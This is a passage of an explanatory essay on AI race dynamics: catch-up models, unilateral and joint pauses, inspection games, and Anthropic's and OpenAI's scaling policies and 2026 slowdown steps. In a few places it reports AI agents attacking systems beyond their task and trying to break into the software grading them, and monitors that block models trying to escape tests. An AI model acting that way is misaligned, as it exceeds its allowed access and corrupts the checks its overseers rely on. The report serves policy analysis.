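For a six-month lead, Gan uses a u, the ratio of diffusion to the follower's own research, of about 3.9. If the follower's own research adds 1 unit of capability a month, diffusion adds 3.9, for a total of 4.9. At that speed, a six-month lead is a gap of about 29 units, of which diffusion closes about 13% a month. The follower catches up in about 12 months (the natural logarithm of 4.9, or 1.59, divided by 0.13), which is twice the raw lead. It closes the first half of the gap in less than four months but needs more than eight for the second half, when it has little left to copy.

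Gan worked backwards to the 3.9 from two judgements in the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals from August 2026, rather than measuring it. *How to pace the US frontier* puts the American lead over China at four to eight months, which fits the lag that Epoch AI measured, and estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted. The year is a guess, because no leader has ever stopped. If it is right, the follower gets 94% of its progress from the leader if the lead is four months, and 58% if it is eight. If the follower learned nothing from the leader, it would close a six-month lead in only six months, or in 4.4 if it also had as much computing power.

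A leader can also slow down without stopping. The follower can't overtake as long as the leader moves at least as fast as the follower's own research, because the follower gains nothing from diffusion once they are level. In Gan's main version, where computing power and research speed grow over time, the follower's own research runs at only 13% of the leader's full speed. The leader can match that with just under 0.9% of its computing power, but could lose the lead with less. If three laboratories all used 0.06%, which was their best common pace, a foreign rival would overtake them all after about 14 months, so a rule designed only for domestic companies could set a pace that is much too slow.

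Governments might also lengthen the catch-up time. Halving the rate of diffusion, for example through better security at AI companies, adds about three months. Halving the growth of the follower's research capacity, which represents chip controls of the kind Amodei favours, adds just over one month. But a 10% cut in diffusion and a 10% cut in the follower's own research each add 0.6 months, so these results don't show that security is the better tool in general. Gan doesn't estimate what either measure would cost or whether it is feasible.

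### Early pauses and late slowdowns

The table shows what Gan's leader achieves by holding back in different ways while the follower races. The first three columns of figures are for the case where the danger from both countries ends as soon as one finishes the takeoff. The last is for the case where the follower stays dangerous until it finishes too.

| What the leader does | Chance of catastrophe | Leader causes it | Follower causes it | Chance if the follower stays dangerous |
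|---|---|---|---|---|
| Races at full speed | 80% | 67% | 13% | 99% |
| Pauses for 12 months and works on safety | 29% | 19% | 10% | 94% |
| Pauses for 12 months and only serves customers | 71% | 53% | 18% | 96% |
| Puts 5% of computing power into research and 25% into safety throughout | 41% | 11% | 31% | 86% |
| Keeps racing, but moves 20% of computing power from customers to safety | 57% | 41% | 16% | 99% |
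| Keeps its monthly risk under a ceiling | 97% | 49% | 47% | 99% |
| Uses only older models for its research | 87% | 51% | 36% | 97% |

The leader pauses for 12 months at the start of the takeoff, when models are least dangerous, and the follower catches up just as the pause ends. By then the leader has four times as much computing power as when it paused, so it pulls ahead again and still finishes first.

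The benefit of a pause depends on how the leader uses its computing power. If it moves its research computing power into safety, safety's share of its computing power rises from 5% to 55%. By Gan's formulas, the leader then learns about safety roughly 2.2 times as fast as usual, and a year of this cuts the danger at each later level of capability by almost 90%. If it gives all its computing power to customers, it learns at half the usual rate, because Gan assumes that half of ordinary safety learning needs no dedicated computing power. A year of this cuts the later danger by only about 40%.

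A risk ceiling limits the leader's chance of causing a catastrophe in any one month. It has little effect early, when the danger is low, and slows the leader most near the end of the takeoff. A rule that companies may use only older models for AI research also matters most late, because research in Gan's model speeds up tenfold over the takeoff as models improve.

Slowing down in the upper half of the capability scale is dangerous because it gives the follower, which has much less safety knowledge, time to catch up. Gan puts three quarters of the danger in that half. A leader at full speed crosses it in about three months and finishes while the follower is still in the lower half. Under the ceiling, the chance that the leader causes a catastrophe falls by 18 percentage points, but the chance that the follower does rises by 34.

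A government that watched only its own companies would think either policy was working. If the follower is left out, the ceiling lowers the risk from 75% to 65%, and the rule on older models lowers it to 68%.

The AI Futures Project recommends nearly the opposite. It thinks the best form of regulation, if governments can run it competently, is a risk ceiling, with outside assessors estimating each company's risk. It rates fixed shares of computing power lower because they slow companies mostly at low levels of capability. Its example of fixed shares is 70% for customers, 25% for safety and 5% for research, the same split that has a 41% risk in Gan's table.

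Gan's result is a good reason not to adopt a ceiling that ignores foreign rivals, but it doesn't settle the disagreement. The AI Futures Project wants to slow down late partly because more capable AI could help with safety research, which would make each month more valuable. Gan's comparison leaves out this benefit because he assumes that a month of safety research is worth the same at every level of capability. His ceiling also stays in place while the follower closes in, whereas the AI Futures Project would relax it if China sped up. The project concedes that spending time at lower capability levels may be better if companies can't prevent theft and distillation.

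### If finishing first doesn't end the danger

The 29% and the 97% both depend on the assumption that the first country to finish ends the danger from the other. Gan states that he assumes this and does not derive it. He suggests that the winner might end the danger through "a defensive intervention". In practice, it would have to act quickly, using its new AI to protect everyone from the follower's programme or to shut that programme down.

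If the follower stays dangerous until it finishes too, the 12-month pause lowers the risk of catastrophe only from 99% to 94%, and few governments would give up a lead for that.

Under this assumption the ceiling no longer backfires, because the risk is 99% with or without it. In a race the follower would reach the dangerous levels anyway, a little later. The backfire test from the start of this discussion would not have predicted Gan's 97%, because his follower is already going as fast as it can and takes up none of the work the leader forgoes, which makes the substitution share zero. In his model the ceiling does harm only because it delays the point at which the leader can end the danger from the follower. Anyone who cites the 97% against restraint therefore has to believe that winning would give the leader this power.

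If winning wouldn't, the leader does best in Gan's comparison by going very slowly, with 0.85% of its computing power in research and 25% in safety. It then takes almost four years to finish, and the risk is 67%. The follower has much less to copy, so it also moves more slowly and has longer to learn about safety. Here the leader's restraint makes the follower safer, the opposite of what people fear.

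The follower's own safety work matters even more. If the follower learned about safety as fast as the leader normally does, the risk would be 94% if both countries raced, roughly the combined risk from two separate 75% risks, and 62% if the leader paused for 12 months. If the follower instead kept its slower safety programme but adopted half of the leader's safety progress, the risk with the same pause would be 47%. A leader that doubts it could shut down its rival's programme therefore has a strong reason to share its safety research.

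Gan also assumes that the follower keeps going at full speed, which may be too pessimistic. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) argue that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence, and that the United States could provoke the race it fears. If China slowed down when the United States did, an American pause would achieve more than Gan calculates.

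A slower takeoff would make a pause less useful. If the takeoff lasted 36 months at full speed, the best pause would start almost 15 months in and leave a 49% risk, compared with 87% in a race.

### When a laggard cuts corners

In Gan's model, the follower is equally careless no matter how far behind it is. In earlier models of races between countries, which built on the 2013 model, the follower chooses how careful to be.

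*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models two states developing a risky technology, such as a new weapon. At any time, either can deploy what it has or wait until it understands the technology better. In the model, the state that is behind cuts corners only if it is very hostile to the leader and close enough to have a real chance of winning.

A simplified version of their model shows why. Suppose the laggard is sure to lose if it waits. If it deploys now, it has a chance p of winning and a chance q of causing a disaster that hurts both states. Count a disaster as a loss of 1 and a rival's victory as a loss of e, which is the enmity of the 2013 model. Deploying now is the better choice when:

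p × e > q × (1 − e)

In an invented example, gambling gives the laggard a 19% chance of winning and an 11% chance of disaster. A laggard with an enmity of 0.6 gambles, because 0.6 × 0.19 (0.114) is more than 0.4 × 0.11 (0.044). One with an enmity of 0.3 waits, because 0.3 × 0.19 (0.057) is less than 0.7 × 0.11 (0.077). If the laggard is so far behind that its chance of winning is only 4%, it waits even with an enmity of 0.6, because 0.6 × 0.04 (0.024) is less than 0.044.

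A pause can make a rival more careful or less. A hostile rival that was close behind and already taking risks can be more careful once it catches up, because it can then deploy an equally powerful system more safely. But a rival that had given up may start taking risks if the leader's pause gives it a chance to win.

Emery-Xu and colleagues reach a less hopeful conclusion about close races. If states know each other's capabilities and even a small lead decides the race, the leader's safety level is its lead divided by the enmity, e, as in the 2013 model. The laggard's safety level is (1 − e) times the leader's. With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader chooses 0.4 and the laggard 0.2. Halving the lead halves both, so a pause that let the laggard draw closer would make both states less careful.

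The two models differ mainly in what a state gains by waiting. In the model of Stafford and colleagues, a state that waits learns to use the technology safely, so evenly matched rivals can both hold back. In the other, a state can become safer only by giving up performance, which it can't do in a close race without falling behind. Gan's pause relies on the first, more hopeful view, since the leader uses the year to learn.

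States that can't see each other's capabilities may take more risks because they wrongly believe they are weak. Emery-Xu and colleagues recount that in 1957 the US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles and would have hundreds by 1959. The United States rapidly built up its missile force in response, and by 1961 it had 40 missiles to the Soviet Union's 4.

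They also find that states take fewer precautions when the loser's precautions affect the overall danger as much as the winner's do. If neither state knows its own capability and each considers losing as bad as a disaster, each takes about half the precautions it would take if only the winner's mattered. A country therefore has less reason to be careful if its rival would stay dangerous even after losing.

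*Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) models developers that buy computing power and divide it between performance and safety. A government can subsidize computing power for one developer, which widens or narrows the gap between it and its rivals. If better performance makes safety only slightly harder, a wider gap pushes the weaker developer to cut corners on safety. If better performance makes safety much harder, a wider gap helps by letting the stronger developer spend more on safety. A subsidy large enough to put the others out of contention can make a disaster very unlikely.

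Helping a developer that is much more careful than its rivals usually makes the outcome safer, at least when only the winner can cause a disaster. But helping one that is only somewhat more careful often makes the outcome more dangerous, partly because the rival cuts corners to keep up and the careful developer can't make up for the difference. Jensen and colleagues tested these claims by computer over many settings but did not prove them, so there may be exceptions.

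The online race that Fernández Domingos and Han ran is only weak evidence that real laggards cut corners.

Sharing safety research with a rival that is behind can also backfire. Stafford and colleagues find that making a very risky technology somewhat safer can lead states to deploy it when they would otherwise have waited, which may raise the total risk. The follower in Gan's model races whatever the risk, so safer technology wouldn't change its decision. The case for sharing is therefore clearer if the rival is already racing than if fear of an accident is holding it back.

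### A pause on both sides

In Gan's model, if the first country to finish ends the danger, a 12-month pause by both countries leaves a 27% chance of catastrophe, only slightly below the 29% if the leader pauses alone. A joint pause can last longer, though, because neither country gains on the other. A joint pause of 24 months cuts the risk to 7%, and one of 36 months cuts it to 2.3%. But if the follower stays dangerous until it has finished too, a 24-month joint pause still leaves a 79% risk.

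Each government would be tempted to cheat. Gan gives each country's outcomes illustrative values: 2.5 if both pause, 1.0 if both race, 3.2 for a country that secretly advances while the other does nothing, and 0.6 for a country that waits while the other advances. Without inspections, each country does better by advancing, whatever the other does, so both race and each gets 1.0 instead of 2.5.

Inspections can change this. If they catch a cheating country in time, the other country restarts its own programme and the cheat gets only 1.0. Cheating then stops being worthwhile once the chance of being caught in time reaches 32%. That threshold is fairly low, but at 32% a country that cheated anyway would succeed about two times in three, and a nervous government might not accept that risk.

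Inspectors have less time to catch a cheat as the pause goes on. Both countries keep adding computing power, so a secret programme that starts later moves faster, even though the visible gap hasn't changed. At the start of the pause, a follower that cheated would need 12 months to pass the leader. A year later it would need 8.6 months, and after two years 5.7. Inspections therefore have to become more intensive, and eventually they cost more than the agreement is worth, which happens in month 19 in Gan's example. If inspections cost half as much, the agreement could last until about month 32, and if they cost twice as much, it could never start. If both countries also did the same amount of safety research and let inspectors check it, the agreement could last until month 25.

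An agreement would be even harder between closely matched countries. A follower that is six months behind but has as much computing power as the leader could catch up in 4.4 months. If inspections cost as much as Gan assumes, no agreement between the two would hold, even at the start.

These dates are calculated from invented values, on the assumption that passing the paused leader would be a decisive victory. In Gan's own simulation, a follower that cheats from the first day passes the leader, but the leader restarts and still finishes the takeoff first. Cheating helps the follower only if it could do something useful with a temporary lead. Even with good inspections, both countries may race simply because each expects the other to, as in Fudenberg and Koh's game between firms.

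An agreement also depends on each country believing that the other would restart if it caught it cheating. When Gan puts his simulated risks into the game, a race from the start of the pause carries an 80% chance of catastrophe. A leader that discovered cheating would rather stay paused than join that race, and the follower would know it. The threat to restart becomes believable only after about six months of safety research have made a race less deadly, and the agreement can then last only until month 10. If full speed carried a 25% risk instead, the threat would be believable from the first day, but the agreement would offer so little benefit that inspections would stop being worthwhile almost immediately.

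## Company pledges to pause and the 2026 slowdown steps

Governments would have to negotiate the joint pauses in these models, but a company can stop on its own, and some have promised to do so under certain conditions. Anthropic made such a promise in 2023 that did not depend on what its rivals did. Anthropic and OpenAI later changed their rules to take rivals into account, and by late 2026 both were proposing limits for the whole industry.

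### Anthropic's promise of 2023

Version 1.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (Anthropic, 2023), which took effect on 19 September 2023, sorted models into AI Safety Levels, each requiring stronger protections than the one below. The levels were loosely based on those American laboratories use for dangerous germs. Level 2 covered the Claude model available at the time. Level 3 covered models that would substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse, or that showed early signs of being able to copy themselves and keep running without human help. Before training a Level 3 model, Anthropic had to secure its weights well enough that criminals would probably fail to steal them and a hostile state could steal them only at significant expense.

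Anthropic promised to pause "whenever our scaling ability outstrips our ability to comply with the safety procedures". It would test for dangerous abilities after every fourfold increase in effective computing power and at least every three months. It designed the tests to trigger while a model was still some way short of having those abilities. If a model triggered a test before the protections were ready, Anthropic would stop training until they were. If the model already had the dangerous abilities, staff would lock down the weights and executives would consider deleting them. The company also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause. *Responsible Capability Scaling*, Anthropic's statement welcoming a British government proposal, describes the pause as perhaps the most notable part of a policy the company was adopting unilaterally.

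Anthropic said in a footnote that it would measure a model's risk against a world without advanced AI, ignoring what other companies' models could already do. Otherwise one dangerous release would make every later one look harmless. It wrote that the fact that other models pose a catastrophic risk "does not mean it is acceptable for ours to". The one exception was that Anthropic might loosen its restrictions substantially, after consulting governments, if a clearly bad actor, such as a rogue state, was building AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, and if AI would help to stop it.

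### Clauses about careless rivals

In October 2024 Anthropic added a footnote to its *Responsible Scaling Policy* about what it might do if another developer crossed a danger threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protections. Anthropic might then lower its own protections, "because the incremental increase in risk attributable to us would be small". It kept the clause in the May 2025 version.

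OpenAI announced a similar clause on 15 April 2025 in *Our updated Preparedness Framework*. The full wording is in section 4.3 of the *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI's rules for models with dangerous abilities, under the heading "Marginal risk".

| Policy | When a rival's conduct counts | What the company may do | What it must do in return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, September 2023 | A bad actor's recklessness makes a global catastrophe imminent | Loosen its restrictions substantially | Consult governments and publish its reasons as far as possible |
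| Anthropic, October 2024 and May 2025 | A rival passes a danger threshold, or soon will, without equivalent safeguards, and this seriously endangers the world | Lower its required safeguards | Acknowledge the overall risk from AI, including its own, and press the US government to regulate |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | OpenAI has rigorously confirmed that a rival developed or released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards | Adjust its safeguards against that kind of risk | Find no meaningful increase in overall risk, announce the change, and stay more protective than the rival |

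Of the two later clauses, OpenAI's is stricter. Anthropic could lower its safeguards based on a forecast, while OpenAI has to wait for the event itself and must keep its safeguards above the rival's. But Anthropic's clause had the better remedy, since a company that lowers its safeguards because of an industry-wide problem ought to ask governments to fix it.

These clauses rest on a weaker claim than the backfire argument, that holding back no longer makes the world safer because the danger already exists. The claim is fairly convincing for some kinds of misuse. Once anyone can download a model as good at hacking as GLM-5.3, strict filters on an equally good closed model protect people less. The claim is much less convincing for the risk that a company loses control of its own AI, because a second unsafe system can still do harm even if a rival already has one.

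Small increases also add up when several companies use the same clause. Suppose a careless release raises the yearly chance of a catastrophic attack from 1% to 5%, and each other company that relaxes its safeguards adds 0.3 points. Each can reasonably call its own contribution too small to matter, but after five have relaxed their safeguards, the chance is 6.5%. OpenAI's rule that it must stay more protective than the rival wouldn't prevent this, because all five could set their safeguards just above the least careful developer's. Anthropic's 2023 footnote would have prevented it by ruling out the comparison altogether.

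### Why Anthropic dropped the promise

In the policy it adopted on 24 February 2026, Anthropic claimed that a lone pause would let the least careful developers set the pace. In its announcement of the policy, Anthropic (2026) gave three other reasons, none of which depended on careless rivals.

The first reason was that nobody could tell when a model had crossed a threshold. Anthropic's models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing didn't show that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial gave ambiguous results, and stronger models had arrived by then. The second reason was that the US government had shifted its focus to competitiveness and growth and had barely begun to act on safety. The third was that a single company might be unable to provide the protections for higher levels. RAND, a research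 institute, had said that a security standard meant to stop the most capable states from stealing a model was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies.

The third reason is the most serious. Anthropic had promised to pause until it built something no company can build, so it would have had to stop indefinitely while everyone else carried on. It said it could have defined the higher levels so loosely that it would always comply, but thought this would defeat the purpose. The first reason is a weaker case for dropping the pledge, because a developer that can't tell whether its model is dangerous has more reason to be careful. Anthropic says it did take the cautious view in unclear cases, and put its Level 3 protections in place in May 2025 at reasonable cost. But it complained that ambiguous results made it hard to persuade anyone else.

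Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) replaces the old promise with three commitments that depend on competitors. If Anthropic has clear evidence that it is well ahead, it will delay as long as necessary to make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, but only "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". If it has strong evidence that every competitor at the same level can make such a case, it will delay until it can too. If a competitor adopts a better protection at a cost Anthropic could also bear, Anthropic will make a significant effort to catch up, but will not necessarily delay anything. The first two commitments apply only to models that could replace Anthropic's entire research staff at a competitive cost, or that have dramatically accelerated AI progress.

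These commitments make sense for a company that believes the backfire argument, because it gives up nothing to a careless rival in either of the first two cases. If several companies are close together and some are careless, which resembles the position Anthropic says it expects, it promises only to "strongly consider" a pause, a reservation it added in April 2026. Anthropic also admits that it will often lack the information to know which case it is in.

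### What Anthropic does alone and what it asks of others

In June 2026, Anthropic asked frontier developers to build a way to slow down or pause together, with checks on compliance, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic urges a coordinated, verifiable pause for frontier AI*. The developers would use it if AI began to improve itself faster than society could manage. By September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, thought the time to slow down had come.

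In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) describes two things that persuaded him. The first was that AI had been improving drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its own successors. The second was an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, in which a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack and tried to break into the software that was grading them. The damage was small, but Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with the same faults could take over much of the internet.

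He had not favoured a pause in 2023 because models then were too weak to deceive anyone or act on their own, so researchers would have learned little from the extra time. He argues that current models provide plenty of useful evidence about what goes wrong. He thinks spending one or two extra years on alignment (making models do what people intend) before AI reaches critical levels could greatly reduce the risk.

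Amodei's plan has three steps. Companies would let outside evaluators work inside them with roughly the access of an employee. Companies and governments in the democracies would then agree on safety standards and limits on speed. He says this step raises legal difficulties and needs government support. Finally, the United States would try to coordinate with China while keeping its controls on chip exports. Amodei committed Anthropic only to the first step, and the other two depend on other companies and governments.

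On 30 November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed principles for American legislation and described further steps that Anthropic was taking by itself. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) lists most of these steps.

| Subject | What Anthropic does alone | What Amodei asks of industry and governments |
|---|---|---|
| Outside evaluators | Has begun working with evaluators inside the company | A law requiring every frontier company to admit them |
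| Training the next model | Delays pretraining from November to January, at least six weeks | Limits on the pace of the whole frontier |
| Using new models to build better ones | Waits 14 days, as an experiment | A wait of 60 to 90 days, which a regulator could lengthen |
| Releasing models | Paused general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improved | Government power to block a release, a training run or internal use |
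| China | Nothing it can do alone | Talks on safety, while keeping export controls |

Pretraining is the first long stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic wanted time to improve its alignment work and the security of its model weights, and would extend the delay if it was not satisfied by January. It also moved more than 100 technical employees from the teams that make models more capable to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, after moving dozens in the preceding months. Smaller-scale research continues, and Amodei expects it to make up some of the lost time, "but far from all".

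Anthropic's own policy did not require any of this. Amodei says that American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so Anthropic probably can't claim the clear lead that would trigger a delay, and it has not said that all its competitors are safe. Still, its 14-day wait is only between a sixth and a quarter of the wait it wants the law to require of everyone. One would expect that gap if Gan is right that a laboratory will accept far less delay alone than under a common rule.

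### How much time the steps buy

The next day, the AI Futures Project estimated that the six-week pretraining delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, though it thinks its model slightly underestimates the effect (Lifland 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). The project estimated that the 14-day wait, if Anthropic kept it up throughout the takeoff, would postpone AI that can fully automate AI research by about 2 weeks and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by about 4 weeks. The second delay is probably longer because each model helps to build the next, so every wait also delays later models.

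StanislavKrym's LessWrong post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) quotes Amodei calling six weeks "very substantial" in a race this close. Amodei is measuring the delay to the start of a training run, while Lifland is measuring the delay to the date on which AI becomes dangerous. During the pause, Anthropic's researchers can keep improving the methods that the run will use. Lifland's estimate implies that they make up more than 90% of the six weeks, which is hard to reconcile with Amodei's "far from all". The estimate comes from a forecasting model whose inputs are guesses, so the two may disagree less than it appears. Still, a company that postpones one stage of its work but keeps its researchers busy does seem to replace some of the activity it gave up.

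A delay of 2 or 3 days gives rivals almost nothing, so the backfire argument hardly applies, but it also adds almost no time for safety work. Any benefit would come from what Anthropic does during the six weeks. Having more than 100 skilled people work on safeguards could help a good deal, and would help even without the delay. Better security could also help preserve the American lead.

The 60-to-90-day wait that Amodei recommends for everyone is a much larger step. Lifland estimates that it would delay automated AI research by about 2 months and automated white-collar work by about 3.5 to 5 months, generously assuming that it began in January 2027 and covered every small improvement to a model. If only American companies had to wait, the white-collar delay would equal half or more of the seven-month average lag that Epoch AI measured for China. The United States would probably lose less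 of its lead than that, because Chinese companies would have less American progress to copy, but the loss would still be large enough for a rival's response to matter.

Outsiders can't easily check even the small step. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining some models and would have spent those weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another replied that a fake pause announced so publicly would provoke a whistleblower. Amodei wants embedded evaluators to verify that a company keeps its promises, and they could settle the question if Anthropic let them publish the answer.

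### Whether rivals followed

Amodei argues that one company's good practices spread to others, which he calls a "race to the top". For example, when someone joins Anthropic because of a particular safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says that once those companies have heard this from a few people, they almost always become much more interested in the practice. If he is right, Anthropic's restraint reduces the danger from its rivals as well as from itself, as in Glover's spiral of refusals.

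The earliest evidence for this is encouraging but ambiguous. Anthropic says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months of its 2023 policy. But in that policy Anthropic said it was following proposals from governments in Britain, the European Union and the United States, as well as a framework that the researcher Paul Christiano and the evaluation group ARC Evals were developing. Its rivals could have drawn on the same sources. Weaker rules may spread in the same way. OpenAI's clause about careless rivals came six months after Anthropic's.

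In autumn 2026 OpenAI took steps similar to Anthropic's. On 30 November its chief executive, Sam Altman, and president, Greg Brockman, wrote that OpenAI had paused the training and evaluation of its top models in September, "at a real competitive cost to OpenAI", according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026). They also proposed that companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and that each company show its safeguards work before passing a limit. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*, reports that the limits could loosen as safety techniques and human abilities improved. Altman and Brockman said they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future, and that every frontier laboratory should be willing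 to make the same commitment.

OpenAI's proposal can't have been an imitation of Amodei's November essay, because the two companies published on the same day. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had also called for shared limits a week earlier, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*. Amodei's September essay could have influenced the proposal, but both companies were also reacting to the same events. OpenAI's agents had caused the incident that alarmed Amodei, so OpenAI had its own reason to stop and investigate. By 2 September, Fortune (2026) was reporting new monitoring at both companies. OpenAI had tools that would pause a model automatically if staff couldn't resolve an alert within 30 minutes, and Anthropic had a system that blocked a model's attempts to break out of a test. Anthropic had also moved about 150 product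 engineers to security work, starting in April.

OpenAI's essays don't propose outside checks, the step Anthropic cares about most, which suggests that OpenAI isn't copying Anthropic. Pachocki's measure is perplexity, which is how well a model predicts text, and OpenAI would calculate it on its own private code. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied on 4 December that each company measures perplexity on different code, so their scores can't be compared. He added that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have nearly the same score although o1 is much more capable, because o1's extra capability came from later training. A limit on perplexity would therefore push companies to do more of that later training, which Kaplan thinks may be more dangerous.

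This disagreement is a reason to think that each company reached its position separately. Both agree that someone should set limits, but each wants a limit it can measure its own way, and neither has offered to let the other decide when it has gone too far.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September is better evidence of influence, though still weak. Amodei says it called for industry-wide steps similar to the embedded evaluators he had proposed earlier that month. But outside inspection is an old idea, and Amodei compares his evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. Officials alarmed by the same incident could easily have arrived at the idea without him. Amodei still thinks legislation is necessary.

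Imitation would be easier to see if a company with no serious incident of its own took a costly step that Anthropic had taken first. Google is the obvious company to watch. Rojas notes that Google and OpenAI have so far kept updating their models frequently.

### Whether the United States should pause alone

Nobody in this dispute thinks a six-week delay is enough. They disagree about whether the United States should stop its frontier companies altogether, without waiting for China.

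Amodei says that stopping or pausing is "both infeasible and undesirable" for three reasons: authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, the benefits of AI are very large, and he believes that companies can build it safely. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed AI could be built safely. This is consistent with his fear of leaving the field to others. If nobody can build AI safely, then Anthropic is no safer than its rivals, the risk ratio is about 1, and its withdrawal does no harm on the backfire test. His case against a pause therefore depends heavily on his confidence that careful companies can succeed.

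Roger Dearnaley, another commenter on StanislavKrym's post, put rough numbers on this. If things have about an 80% chance of going well when Anthropic builds advanced AI quickly, and only about 60% when somebody else does, then stopping alone is a bad bet. The calculation also needs the chance that Anthropic gets there first, and it assumes that rivals would be just as careless without Anthropic. If Anthropic has a one in three chance of being first, staying in the race gives the world a 67% chance of a good outcome, and leaving gives it 60%. That advantage of about 7 points would vanish if Anthropic's departure relieved enough pressure on the others to raise their chance from 60% to 67%. Dearnaley's figures are guesses, but they show that a developer can be much safer than its rivals and still have only a modest case for staying.

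The AI Futures Project wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and to convince China that the Americans are serious. The United States would then try very hard to negotiate a slowdown that covers both countries. American companies would resume only if the talks failed and the Chinese leadership seemed determined to race regardless. They would then go as slowly as they could without losing to China, while the United States looked for ways to slow China down.

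Lifland and Amodei disagree mainly about how long it will take to make AI safe. Amodei hopes that one or two more years would greatly reduce the risk, and the American lead, extended by export controls, might provide much of that time. Lifland thinks it will take many years to learn how to make superintelligent AI safe. No American lead is that long, so he concludes that only an agreement with China can provide the time. If Amodei's estimate is right, negotiations with China are useful but not essential.

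The AI Futures Project's plan is weakest between the pause and the restart. China would gain on the United States during the talks, so its negotiators could benefit from dragging them out. If the talks failed, the Americans would resume with a smaller lead and less room to go slowly. A deadline would help if China believed it. The plan's advantage is that the Americans would have something to offer, and they would be more convincing in asking China to stop than if they were still racing at full speed.

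Some advocates of a pause argue that an American pause would slow everyone, even without an agreement. Chinese developers would have less American work to learn from, and if Rendall and colleagues are right that China isn't set on racing, its leaders may welcome a chance to slow down. The argument applies only to a pause by all the leading American companies. If Anthropic stopped alone, Chinese developers could still learn from OpenAI and Google.

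Critics of a unilateral pause reply that slower rivals eventually catch up, so a pause longer than the catch-up time would put China ahead, with whatever safety practices its companies then had. They are right that a pause can't be indefinite if China keeps going. Their argument is weaker when they treat every pause as indefinite, because a pause of a few months would leave the United States ahead if the AI Futures Project is right about the catch-up time.

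The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) that Anthropic could keep much of its good influence without leading. He accepts that the company's example improves its rivals' practices, but says that it also speeds them up, since they try to catch up with whoever is at the frontier. Amodei concedes that being ahead accelerates the field, and that his race to the top works from second place, only less powerfully. Mowshowitz considers even Anthropic's best practices far from adequate. On China, he agrees with Amodei that the United States has other ways to hold the country back, including stricter export controls now before Congress, and enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions.
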